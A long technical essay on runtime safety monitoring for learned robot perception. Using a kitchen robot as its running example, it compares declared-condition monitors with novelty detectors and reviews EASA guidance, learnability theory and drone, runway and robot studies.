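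The objection identifies a weakness, but it isn't a reason to replace the condition monitor with a novelty detector. The claim that the robot is safe inside its domain already depends on the list, because a kitchen with a dog in it counts as inside. The developers would have to defend the list even if they installed no monitor. However, the condition monitor doesn't help them defend it. Even ten thousand hours in which all six checks passed would not show that no other check was needed, though a single novelty alarm might lead the developers to add one.

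### What EASA asks for

Aviation guidance calls for both kinds of monitoring. Under objective EXP-05 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024), developers should design the system so that it can monitor whether its inputs stay within the declared domain, in both range and distribution.

A condition monitor can check the range, while checking the distribution calls for a statistical monitor. Suppose the kitchen robot's developers did most of their tests between 300 and 600 lux, and the office then moves the robot to a room where the light stays between 200 and 220 lux. Every reading is within the declared range, but after a week the distribution is plainly different from the one in the tests. The objective does not specify how to detect this, so the developers could score each input for novelty or compare a week of readings with the original data.

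Two further objectives extend the monitoring to whether the outputs stay within the expected performance (EXP-06) and whether the system's confidence in them is high enough (EXP-07). Developers should also record the results of all this monitoring in enough detail to establish the nature, time and severity of each deviation and to reconstruct the inputs and outputs that led to it. One purpose of these records is to keep assessing safety once the system is in service. EASA gives the example of checking whether the inputs have drifted from the initial assumptions about the domain, which is similar to using novelty alarms after the kitchen robot is deployed.

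Developers still have to define and verify the operating domain before they rely on a monitor. *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes rigorous definition and verification of the domain as a critical requirement of EASA's framework, and cites two other objectives, DM-08 and LM-16. A team could not meet these just by adding a monitor and observing what triggers it.

None of this binds the maker of a kitchen robot, and EASA describes the second issue as not yet definitive. That issue covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. A robot that clears tables by itself is closer to what EASA calls "advanced automation", where the person may be elsewhere or absent. EASA (2026) added this level, along with reinforcement learning, in a proposed third issue that was open for comments until 12 August. In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications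 for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Both texts are proposals, so a team using the 2024 objectives as a model should check them against the final versions.

EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, suggests questions that regulators could ask developers. Some are about the boundaries of the intended domain and what the system should not be used for. Others, under a separate heading, are about how developers will detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The kitchen robot's developers could answer the first group with their six conditions and the results of the staged exits, but they would need the reviewed novelty alarms, or something like them, to answer the second.

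## Which kind of monitor catches conditions nobody foresaw?

Both kinds of monitor can catch some conditions that nobody foresaw. The novelty detector is the usual choice because nobody has to list the hazards in advance, but it reacts only to conditions that change the values it scores, and many dangerous conditions don't. A condition monitor can stop the robot for an unforeseen cause if that cause pushes a declared quantity past its limit, or if the developers wrote the rule as a list of what is permitted.

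### Five kinds of unforeseen condition

Suppose a film crew sets up lamps in the office kitchen, raising the light to 5,000 lux. The kitchen robot's developers never considered film crews, but they declared a maximum of 1,000 lux, and the light check compares the reading with that limit whatever the source. A condition monitor therefore catches *an extreme value of a declared attribute*. A novelty detector might miss it, because the camera's automatic exposure can keep the image looking normal.

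For an office party, somebody hangs paper streamers from the ceiling, low enough to tangle in the robot's arm. These are *an undeclared attribute that changes the image*. All six declared conditions still hold, so the condition monitor raises no alarm. The novelty detector may catch the streamers, because the camera records them and the reference images contain none. It is less likely to catch a dog asleep under a table, which might fill 2% of the picture and barely change a score computed from the whole image. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images, offers some evidence that detectors miss such small details. Only one of its detectors compared small patches as well as the whole image, and it came first for four of the eight vision-language models tested.

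Spray polish can leave a film on the tiles that makes them slippery without changing how they look. If the robot's sensors give the same readings with and without the film, neither kind of monitor can react before the wheels reach it, because both work only from those readings. Sinha and colleagues describe the general case, in which an important feature that nobody observes differs between training and use, so what the model learned no longer holds. Once the robot is on the film, its wheels slip, as they would on a wet floor. A condition monitor with a limit on slip would react whether the cause was polish, oil or spilled rice.

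A laptop in the dishwasher rack is *a new combination of familiar things*. The training videos contain laptops on tables and plates in the rack, and all six conditions hold. A novelty detector will react only if its features represent where objects are relative to each other, and a detector that checks one property at a time cannot react. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pan on a sofa. A network that learned to recognise cooking items partly from the kitchens around them may not recognise the pan.

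The hardest case is a familiar scene with an unexpected consequence. For example, a new colleague has a severe peanut allergy, and the robot picks up a plate smeared with peanut butter and leaves traces on the next cup it touches. The robot moves exactly as it did in its tests, and its camera shows one more adult at a table. Neither monitor would detect a problem, and a better camera wouldn't help, because the allergy isn't visible. The robot could learn about it only from someone who knows or from a note on the table.

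### Rules that list what is permitted

Suppose painters cover half the kitchen floor with a plastic sheet, which slides and catches in the wheels, and the developers never thought of plastic sheets. If their rule is "stop if the camera shows carpet", the robot drives onto the sheet. If the rule is "proceed only if the classifier recognises the floor as hard and dry", the robot should stop, because it has no confirmation that this floor is permitted. The developers can base the second rule on the list they already have of floors on which they tested the robot, whereas the first would be safe only with a complete list of dangerous floors, which nobody can write.

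The permitted list works only if the classifier can answer "none of these", and an ordinary classifier can't. Suppose the developers trained theirs on two classes, hard floor and carpet. For each image it computes a score *a* for hard floor and a score *b* for carpet, then turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(hard) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The plastic sheet is smooth and shiny, so it scores 3 for hard floor and 0 for carpet. The classifier reports a 95% probability of hard floor, and the robot keeps driving. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so an image that fits neither class can get the same probability as a perfect example of one.

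The developers could require a higher probability before the robot proceeds. Li and colleagues tested this approach and close variants on 14 image classifiers. They set each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, and on average more than 60% of the unfamiliar images passed too.

Another remedy is to add a class called "other" and train the classifier on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as the familiar classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network then put bottles and cans in the "other" class, since they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes. By analogy, a floor classifier that has learned to reject rugs and gravel may reject a doormat and still accept the plastic sheet. Hodge and colleagues find that detectors trained on labelled examples of both familiar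 and unfamiliar data tend to outperform the alternatives, but these detectors need complete and relevant labels, which nobody can supply for a surface they haven't thought of.

A permitted list still makes the problem easier, because the classifier only has to compare a patch of floor with a few tested surfaces instead of scoring a whole kitchen for strangeness. The developers can avoid recognition altogether wherever a measurement can replace it. For the arm, they could write "move only if the space along the arm's path is empty, apart from the cup it is reaching for". A depth camera measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, so the arm would stop for a dog, a streamer or a parrot without any program classifying them. Depth cameras often fail on glass, and the rule doesn't protect against hazards outside the arm's path, but within those limits it covers objects that nobody listed.

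However, the robot will make more unnecessary stops. If the classifier fails to recognise a permitted floor once in 100 checks and the robot checks the floor every metre, it will stop this way about once every 100 metres. It will also stop at every harmless new surface until the developers have tested that surface and added it to the list.

### Why novelty detectors miss unfamiliar inputs

An image that looks strange to a person can still get an ordinary score, because the detector uses features that somebody chose or that a network learned for another purpose. This is why the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks helped so little in detecting dogs.

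Li and colleagues estimated how much of this error a better score could remove. They trained a simple classifier on a network's internal values for both familiar and unfamiliar images. A deployed detector has no such unfamiliar examples to learn from, so this classifier approximates the best result any score on those values could achieve. On the harder test sets, it still confused some familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with the largest network they tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUC was more than 0.05 short of perfect. Real detectors did even worse, mostly because they gave weight to features that did not help distinguish the two groups.

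Generative models learn how probable an image is under the training data, rather than what separates one class from another. They can still misjudge which images are foreign, because being improbable is not the same as being foreign. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single number, which could be the brightness of the kitchen robot's images. Let familiar images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let foreign images have mean 2 and the same spread. The most accurate model of the familiar images is centred on 0, and its score increases with the distance from 0 in either direction. If you draw one image of each kind, the foreign one gets the higher score 86% of the time. With a badly wrong model, centred far below 0, this happens 92% of the time, because the model gives higher scores to brighter images and low scores to unusually dark ones, nearly all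 of which are familiar. But the developers could prefer this model only if they knew beforehand that the foreign images would be brighter.

When images have many pixels, the image with the highest probability density can be one that never occurs. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels that vary independently around mid-grey, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between a real image and a uniformly mid-grey one is then nearly always between 870 and 1,130. The uniform image has a distance of 0, which gives it the highest density. If a tea towel falls over the camera and turns the picture plain grey, a detector that flags only improbable images will score that picture as more normal than any image in the training set.

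The problem also occurs with real images, although they are less tidy than this. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which generative models gave foreign images a higher probability than familiar ones, and in their own test a modern diffusion model failed to tell the two apart. Developers could flag images that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. However, "typical" can be defined in several ways, and Li and colleagues warn that the choice can be arbitrary and change which inputs the detector flags.

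### What the theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, asked whether any method could learn to detect foreign inputs from familiar examples alone. The method has to work for every pair of familiar and foreign distributions in some collection. As the number *n* of examples grows, its expected error must approach the lowest error possible:

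E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0

S is the set of familiar examples, A(S) is the detector the method produces from them, and R is a detector's average error on a mixture of familiar and foreign inputs. The term inf R(h) is the lowest error among the detectors the method could have chosen.

They prove that no method can do this if the collection contains every possible pair. Overlap causes the problem, as with the polished tiles. The same image can come from a clean floor or a slippery one, so the best response depends on how often somebody polishes the floor, and recordings of clean floors contain no information about that.

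Removing the overlap is not always enough. Suppose the robot has recordings at 300 and 400 lux. 350 lux could be an ordinary condition that the recordings happened to skip, or a foreign condition could occupy exactly that gap. The recordings would be the same either way, and adding more makes the gaps smaller without closing them all. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere. They also prove positive results for narrower collections, and find that detection is learnable when foreign images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style.

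Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the prospects for learning detection are better under a weaker definition of learning and some plausible assumptions. Their definition doesn't require one fixed number of examples to be enough for every pair of distributions. They show that detection is then learnable if every foreign input lies more than some known distance τ from all familiar ones. A detector can accept any input within τ of a recorded example and reject everything else. With τ = 50 lux and recordings at 300, 380 and 470 lux, it accepts everything from 250 to 520 lux. As long as the assumption is true, it never accepts a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as recordings fill the familiar range.

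If the familiar inputs also fit in a region of limited size, developers can calculate in advance how many recordings are enough. That number may be too large to be useful in practice. For example, the declared light range of 150 to 1,000 lux divides into 17 steps of 50 lux, and ten attributes with 17 steps each have about two trillion combinations. Garov and Chaudhuri also strengthen one of the negative results by proving that detection can remain impossible, even under their weaker definition, if the only assumption is that familiar and foreign inputs do not overlap.

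For a robot, the distance τ matters most. Streamers may be far from anything in the recordings, but the film of polish is at distance zero from them. Nobody can measure the distance to conditions nobody has encountered, so we can't use the theorem to certify the kitchen robot's detector. The theorem may help explain why detectors often do well in published tests. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the data in those tests may have convenient properties, such as a clear separation.

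Li and colleagues fault the methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs but do not claim that detection is impossible, since a dog plainly differs from a truck. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds that a poor result can also come from an error in the benchmark. In one benchmark, the "unfamiliar" images included a class on which the network had been trained, and correcting this raised the AUC from 0.326 to 0.911. This is a good reason to distrust individual benchmark scores, but it does not refute Li and colleagues, whose evidence comes from clean test sets. *Decodable but Not Detectable* presents its finding as complementary to theirs and reports the same kind of gap between real detectors and ones that have access to unfamiliar examples.

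Better features are a stronger reply. A network trained on a huge variety of images probably has features for dogs and plastic sheets, even if a robot never needed them to clear tables. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that two such networks, DINOv2 and CLIP, detected unfamiliar images much better than networks trained only on the standard ImageNet collection. In one test with closely related categories, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, DINOv2 still accepted 17% of the unfamiliar ones and CLIP accepted 30%.

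Those figures do not hold for every kind of unfamiliar image. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set. At the same 95% setting, every supervised network it tested accepted most of them, even with the best of 21 detectors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared detection methods across 56 networks and found that over 20% of the variation in performance came from the interaction between network and method. Training techniques that made a network more accurate sometimes made detection worse. A robotics team therefore can't rely on a detector's published average and has to test the detector with its own controller, then again after retraining the controller.

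Li and colleagues also question whether detection should be the goal, since developers may benefit more from a controller that copes with dim or noisy images than from one that flags them. The two aims can conflict. When the researchers trained a network to be uncertain about a broad set of unusual images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. This is a reason to train the kitchen robot's monitor separately, so that making it more sensitive doesn't make the controller worse.

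### Robot tests with unexpected conditions

Researchers trained many early robot monitors on past failures. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) surveys this work, including small drones whose monitors were trained on images on which navigation had failed. Such a monitor can recognise failures similar to those in its training data. More recent designs are meant to work without examples of failure.

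*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitoring system called Sentinel, which needs only some successful runs and a written description of the task. It combines two monitors, neither of which scores how unusual an image is.

One of them, called STAC, checks whether the policy's successive predictions agree. Suppose the kitchen robot's policy predicts its next 16 movements, carries out eight of them and then predicts again. The last eight movements of the old prediction and the first eight of the new one cover the same moments. If the old prediction passes a chair on the left and the new one passes it on the right, they conflict. Two predictions can differ by chance, because the policy picks at random between acceptable routes. STAC therefore samples a batch of predictions each time and measures the difference between the old and new distributions.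 It adds up these differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold taken from successful runs.

A policy can also fail while its planned actions stay consistent over time, for example by standing still or by putting a cup in the wrong place. To detect these failures, Sentinel sends video of the run to a vision-language model, along with the task description, the time elapsed and the time allowed. The model then classifies the robot's progress as adequate or not.

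In one simulated test, two mobile arms had to close a box that researchers had resized beyond anything in the training data. The policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three novelty detectors based on image features raised an alarm in every run, including the successful ones. STAC detected 99% of the failures and raised no alarm in 93% of the successes. In tests where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, STAC detected only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% but also increased the false-alarm rate by 7%.

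The real-robot test was much smaller. A mobile robot pushed a chair that could start in positions outside the demonstrations, and the researchers evaluated ten successful runs and ten failed ones. Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm. With so few runs, the true miss rate for such failures could be as high as 26% and the false-alarm rate as high as 39%, each at 95% confidence. The researchers also had only ten successful runs for setting STAC's threshold. Even a threshold at the highest of ten scores guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most one in 11 normal runs.

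Agia calls the failures "unknown" because the monitors had no examples of them. But the researchers chose every change in advance, and they changed only the size or position of familiar objects. The same limitation applies to the real-robot tests described earlier, in which researchers moved an object out of an arm's reach or replaced a white towel with a green one. These experiments show that a monitor can detect a failure without examples of it, but not how often it would catch a condition the researchers hadn't foreseen.

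*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a different kind of consistency check, which tests whether the camera images, the arm's measured position and the recent commands could all belong to one physical movement. This can reveal a frozen camera. If the kitchen robot keeps receiving the same old picture, a novelty detector that scores single images has no basis for flagging it, because the picture itself is familiar. It is wrong only because the arm has moved since it was taken.

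Yu and colleagues tested the system in simulation on 40 tasks, using π0 as the policy. The researchers again chose the disturbances. When they froze the camera images, the system stopped the robot safely in every trial. When they laid a fixed pattern over part of the picture, the success rate fell to 49.3% without the system but was 90.3% with it. The system also raised the success rate from 76.2% to 86.0% when images were delayed, and from 83.1% to 90.1% when commands gradually drifted off course. The overlay result is weak evidence about unforeseen conditions, because the system includes a repair routine made for overlays. The underlying comparison is more general and could in principle reveal the film of polish, since the robot would move differently from what its wheels implied, but nobody has tested it on that.

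A guarantee can cover an unknown failure when the condition that causes it is known. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft that taxied using a network trained on clear mornings. When rain began after 20 seconds, the network's position estimates deteriorated at once, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs. They then calibrated a novelty score to trigger a fallback that did not depend on the network. The guarantee holds however badly the network fails, but the calibration needs examples of the new conditions, so it covers rain only after somebody has foreseen it. The evidence comes from simulated aircraft, but a ground-robot team that expects each new office to differ in unknown ways could follow the same procedure by running a few supervised trials there.

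### Asking a language model whether the scene is odd

A vision-language model adds knowledge that is not in the robot's own training data. The developers could send it a picture of the kitchen every minute and ask whether anything in the picture could make clearing the tables dangerous. It might reply that a dog is lying in front of the dishwasher or that streamers could tangle in the arm, even though nobody declared dogs or streamers. It could also read a note saying "nut-free table, please", so it is the only monitor discussed here that might catch the peanut allergy. Because this alarm names a hazard, a person can check it in seconds.

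The model's answers can also be wrong, and the developers have to measure how often. Sentinel reports figures for a related question, whether the robot is making progress. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a single image from the box-closing task, it reported failure in every run, even the successful ones. With video, it raised no false alarm in 91% of the successful runs but detected only 77% of the failures. In the chair test, it detected nine of the ten failures and raised no false alarms. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do considerably better. But these figures measure how well a model detects that a task is going wrong, not how well it identifies a hazard beforehand, so they can't replace a test of the kitchen robot's question.

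Even a low false-alarm rate matters when real hazards are rare. At one picture a minute, the model checks 9,600 pictures in a month of 20 eight-hour days. Suppose it wrongly reports a hazard in 1% of ordinary pictures, and a real unforeseen hazard turns up once a month. People in the office would get 96 false alarms for each real hazard, and would probably stop reading the alarms. The developers could make the alarms more useful by having the robot slow down, ask a person about the named hazard, and not repeat a question that somebody has already answered.

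Slow responses limit this approach too, as they did for checking conditions stated in words. In Agia's tests, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, so Sentinel uses it only for failures that develop gradually and uses STAC for urgent ones. The kitchen robot could use such a model to inspect the room before work starts.

Simpler vision-language detectors respond faster, but some of them need a list again, because they compare the image with words for familiar things and with a second vocabulary for unfamiliar ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the score that used a second vocabulary beat the best of the other scores for six of the eight models, by 1.4 to 8.7 points, and the results depended heavily on which words the vocabulary contained and how many. A vocabulary taken from a dictionary is far longer than any list the developers would write themselves, so it will contain "dog" and "streamer".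 It is less likely to help with the laptop in the dishwasher, where every object has a familiar name and only the arrangement is wrong.

The developers can measure false alarms by running the model on pictures from ordinary working days. The arithmetic is the same as for the staged exits, except that pictures taken a minute apart are far from independent. To measure misses, they need staged scenes, again preferably chosen by another team. These should include hazards that are visible but small, such as the dog under the table, and hazards that come from an arrangement, such as the laptop in the rack. If an outside company supplies the model, the developers also need to keep using the version they tested, because an update could change both error rates even if the robot stays the same.

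## What has been measured when both run on the same system?

Two aircraft studies ran a condition monitor and a novelty detector on the same system and reported numbers for each. Torens and colleagues flew both on a drone, and Dario and colleagues ran both on stored images of runways. The condition monitor looks very useful in the first study but almost useless in the second. The reasons for this difference matter more for a kitchen robot than the numbers do.

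### The drone flights

In October 2022, Torens and colleagues flew a six-rotor drone over an airfield near Cochstedt, Germany. A small neural network searched the camera images for mannequins, which stood in for people. One monitor checked the drone's height, speed, camera angle and position against declared limits. The other checked the brightness, saturation, entropy and edges of each image. A software switch treated the network's output as trustworthy only if both checks passed.

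The team planned six of the twelve flights outside the declared limits, for example at 80 metres when the maximum was 50, or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees when the maximum was 10. They picked 587 of the 6,993 recorded images at random and marked the 684 objects that the network should have found. Over all 587 images, the network's precision (the share of its detections that were correct) was 0.74, and its recall (the share of objects it found) was 0.51. For only the images from inside the domain, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87.

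This is a large improvement, but its size depends on how often the drone left its domain. If half of the objects were in images from inside the domain, recall outside it must have been about 0.15, since the average of 0.87 and 0.15 is 0.51. At those same recall rates, if only one object in twelve had been in an image from outside, removing those images would have raised overall recall only from 0.81 to 0.87.

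The scores also pool all the violations, so they don't show whether height, speed or camera angle lowered them most. They don't show how many correct detections the filter discarded, either. The figures for inside the domain come from few flights, since one of the six had no mannequins and another ended after two minutes with a power problem.

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second, both well within the declared limits. Brightness, saturation and entropy were much the same as on the other flights. However, the edge measure, which is the share of the picture that a filter marks as edges, was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. Any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups perfectly.

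However, the team chose the blur first and then looked for a property that revealed it, so the result is not a detection rate. They conclude only that detecting blur this way might be feasible. The result also doesn't favour novelty detection over declared limits, because an engineer could write "edges ≥ 0.05" into the specification and a condition monitor would then detect the tape just as well.

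Torens and colleagues report no score for the two monitors together. They also had not yet connected the domain checks to the autopilot, so the tests don't show how a flight would have changed after an alarm.

### Three measures on runway images

Dario and colleagues scored the combination. Their network was tested on detecting the runway in 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in its training data. The condition monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the declared landing approach, and the novelty detector used the same four image properties as the drone's. A third monitor checked whether the values that the network computes just before its output lay within the ranges seen in correct detections.

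The researchers counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew its box too inaccurately. They took their measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, and simplified them to three shares of all the images:

- *Safety gain* is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected.
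- *Residual hazard* is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted.
- *Availability cost* is the share that the network got right and the monitor rejected.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's overall error rate, which was 0.202 here. The last two columns of the table were calculated from the published figures and do not appear in the paper.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
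|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – | 20.2% |
| Condition | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% | 19.9% |
| Model output | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% | 18.1% |
| Condition + novelty | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% | 19.5% |
| Condition + model output | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% | 17.6% |
| Novelty + model output | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% | 18.0% |
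| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the condition monitor and the novelty detector cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, or by 37%. But they also rejected 35% of all the images, and most of these were images the network had handled correctly (27.5% of the full set). Rejecting the same share at random would have removed about 35% of the errors. The images that passed both monitors were hardly safer than the full set, since the network got 19.5% of them wrong, compared with 20.2% overall.

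The condition monitor rejected about 453 images, of which about 102 were errors. A random choice of 453 images would contain 92 errors on average, and would contain at least 102 about one time in ten. The novelty detector caught 91 errors, compared with 85 expected by chance, a difference that is even easier to explain by chance. The model-output monitor rejected only about 234 images but caught 88 errors, compared with 47 expected by chance. These calculations treat the images as independent, but many show the same runway, so chance could produce larger differences than the calculations suggest.

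Dario and colleagues point out that the monitors' combined safety gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains, and they take this as a sign that the monitors complement each other. The result shows that the two monitors mostly reject different images, but not that each one finds a different kind of error. Two monitors that rejected images independently and at random, at the same rates as the condition monitor and the novelty detector, would together reject 36% of the images and have a safety gain of 0.072. The real pair rejected 35% and had a gain of 0.074.

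The published failure rate of 20.2% is slightly inconsistent with the network's recall of 0.781. Every test image contains exactly one runway, so the network should have failed on at least 21.9% of the images. The discrepancy is small compared with the model-output monitor's lead over the other two.

### Why the two monitors did little better than chance

The condition monitor's limits describe a normal landing approach, not the region where the network works. The network made errors on 22% of the images outside those limits and just under 20% of those inside, so crossing a limit barely changed its error rate. One likely reason is that a runway looks much the same from slightly outside the approach as from slightly inside.

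The drone's limits were closer to what its network could handle. Torens and colleagues set these limits with the training data in mind and chose quantities that change how a person looks in the image. Their test flights also went far past the limits. At 80 metres, a person covers about a quarter as many pixels as at 40. A condition monitor will therefore seem to catch many errors if its limits match the network's weaknesses and the tests go far past them. If the kitchen robot's developers tested the light limit only at 5 lux, they would get an impressive result but learn little about performance at 140 lux.

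The novelty detector probably reacted to unfamiliar landscapes. Dario and colleagues give a 1% cut-off for each property as an example. If that cut-off applied at both ends of all four ranges, at most 8% of images like the training data would fail, but the detector rejected 19% of the test images. The training images showed only 22 runways, and the 79 in the test set may have had brighter, greener or more built-up surroundings. A runway in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a desert, can be as easy to find as one among fields.

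The model-output monitor had an advantage because it used the network's response to each image. If the network doesn't clearly distinguish the runway from a nearby road, the values that produce its answer may be unusual even though the image isn't. Even so, the network had been right on 62% of the images this monitor rejected.

### Is catching errors the right test?

The condition monitor did well at detecting domain exits, which is its purpose. It rejected the images taken from outside the declared approach because the researchers gave it the exact position and attitude for each image. The 0.159 in the table refers to images that the network handled correctly, not to false reports of a domain exit.

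A similar objection applies to the original definitions. Guerin and colleagues average each measure over the inputs inside the operating domain. A perfect condition monitor never rejects these inputs, so its safety gain and availability cost would both be zero, however useful it was. Dario and colleagues obtained other values because their test set also included images from outside the domain.

Catching errors is a fair test of a limit meant to prevent errors, but not of one meant to reduce the harm they do. The kitchen robot's light limit is there to prevent errors. If tests showed the same error rate at 100 lux as at 300, the limit would be in the wrong place, and a low safety gain would show this. The ban on children within reach is there because of the harm an error would do. A monitor that stopped the robot for every child might score no better than random rejection, even if it prevented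 the worst injuries.

The general form of the measures can take this into account, because Guerin and colleagues define them in terms of safety and mission scores that add up what happens to the system after each prediction. Failing to detect a pedestrian on the pavement can then count for less than failing to detect one in the road, and an unnecessary rejection can count as dangerous if the system reacts to it dangerously. The version used for the runway images counts every error equally. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions (2024)*, a survey, similarly recommends judging a monitor within the whole system, for example by running the same simulated scenarios with and without it. The survey's measures are how often the monitor prevents a critical failure and how often it intervenes unnecessarily.

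Neither aircraft study did this. An approach that is five degrees off course may need correcting even if the network finds the runway perfectly, but the table does not count detecting the deviation as a success.

### Degraded images

Dario and colleagues then altered every test image in 15 ways, using five kinds of degradation at three strengths. They left the condition monitor out of this test because the position and attitude data stayed the same, so it could not detect any of the changes. The declared domain required clear daylight and no fog, but the image collection had no weather records to check. A real aircraft with a visibility sensor could have checked for fog.

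Some results in the table are percentages calculated from the published figures. A miss here is an image that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted.

| Test images | Network's error rate | Images the novelty detector rejected | Errors the novelty detector missed | Errors the model-output monitor missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 19% | 80% | 80% |
| Light noise | 32% | 99.8% | 0% | 88% |
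| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 0% | 94% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 0% | 78% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 79% | 24% | 78% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 85% | 84% |
| Strong frosted blur | 41% | 72% | 30% | 80% |

The novelty detector caught every error in three of these altered sets because it rejected almost every image. This was reasonable under strong noise, where the network was wrong on 82% of the images. But the network was right on 68% of the images with light noise, and the aircraft would have lost almost all of those correct answers.

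With medium frosted blur, by contrast, the network's error rate rose from 20% to 39%, but the novelty detector rejected 19% of the images, the same share as before the blur, and missed 85% of the errors. Frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, probably scrambles fine detail without changing the overall brightness or colour much, and the scrambled detail can still count as edges. Defocus blur smooths edges away, as the tape on the drone's lens did. If the tape had scrambled the picture instead, the edge measure might not have revealed it.

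The model-output monitor, which had done best on the unaltered images, missed at least 78% of the errors in every row. It missed 94% under strong noise, when the network was failing most often. This monitor checks values produced by the failing network, which Dario and colleagues see as a reason to filter out clearly abnormal images first.

Degraded images are rare in practice, but the novelty detector also rejects many unaltered ones. If one image in 100 had medium defocus blur and the rest were unaltered, the detector would reject about 20% of all images, and only one in 20 of those rejected would be blurred. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

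### Cars, ground robots and robot arms

A search of research papers in October 2026 found no study that ran a declared-condition check and a novelty detector on the same ground robot or robot arm and scored both. The search may have missed such a study. The closest studies found each lack part of this comparison.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used the same three measures on photographs taken from cars. They trained four kinds of classifier to predict from the weather, the type of road, the time of day and the image quality whether an object detector would miss something. All four had a lower safety gain than a monitor that guessed at random, although they also wrongly rejected fewer images. Their own design, which learns readable rules, wrongly rejected only 1.4% of the images but caught only about 4% of the errors. These results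 suggest, as the runway study did, that broad conditions are poor predictors of error on a single image.

The evidence is limited because the researchers tested only on images from inside the domain, assuming that a separate monitor would detect exits from it. They also didn't include a novelty detector. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47, so small differences between the monitors mean little.

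*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) tested two monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 driven around a parking lot. The first compared what a camera network and a laser-scanner network detected near the car. When the researchers placed a box bearing a picture of a car in the vehicle's path, the camera network detected a truck and the laser-scanner network detected no vehicle, so the car made an emergency stop. The second monitor looked for anomalies in the camera image and stopped the car for a person lying on the road. After the researchers retrained the system with recordings of that scene, it recognised the person and the anomaly alarm no longer went off.

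Neither monitor checked declared conditions. Aslam and colleagues tested each one separately, in a single staged scene, and reported no error rates. Once retraining has made a person lying on the road familiar, the car depends on its perception and planning to stop, rather than on the anomaly alarm.

For robot arms, researchers have mostly compared novelty scores with other learned detectors. Park and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance on a real robot running π0.5, using one set of tasks with cubes and another in a kitchen setting. On the cube tasks, its balanced accuracy was 68% both for tasks in its reference data and for other tasks. On the kitchen tasks, it was 78% for tasks in the reference data and 63% for others. These figures measure how well the score recognised failed tasks, but they do not compare it with a check on light, floor or people.

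### What carries over from aircraft

The percentages do not apply to other systems. Guerin and colleagues warn that their measures are valid only for a particular domain and model, and that the same monitoring method may perform differently if either changes. Runway detection is also unusually simple because every image contains one large object of known shape. A kitchen robot has to deal with cups, people and cupboard doors, and each of its movements changes what its camera sees next.

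The conditions in both studies were also easier to monitor than the kitchen robot's. An aircraft can measure its height, speed and tilt with instruments that don't depend on the network, and the runway monitor didn't have to measure them, since it read the exact values stored with each image. The kitchen robot has to find people with a camera before it can count them. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking (2026)*, a study of robot navigation, notes that "a stop rule cannot react to a person the detector never sees".

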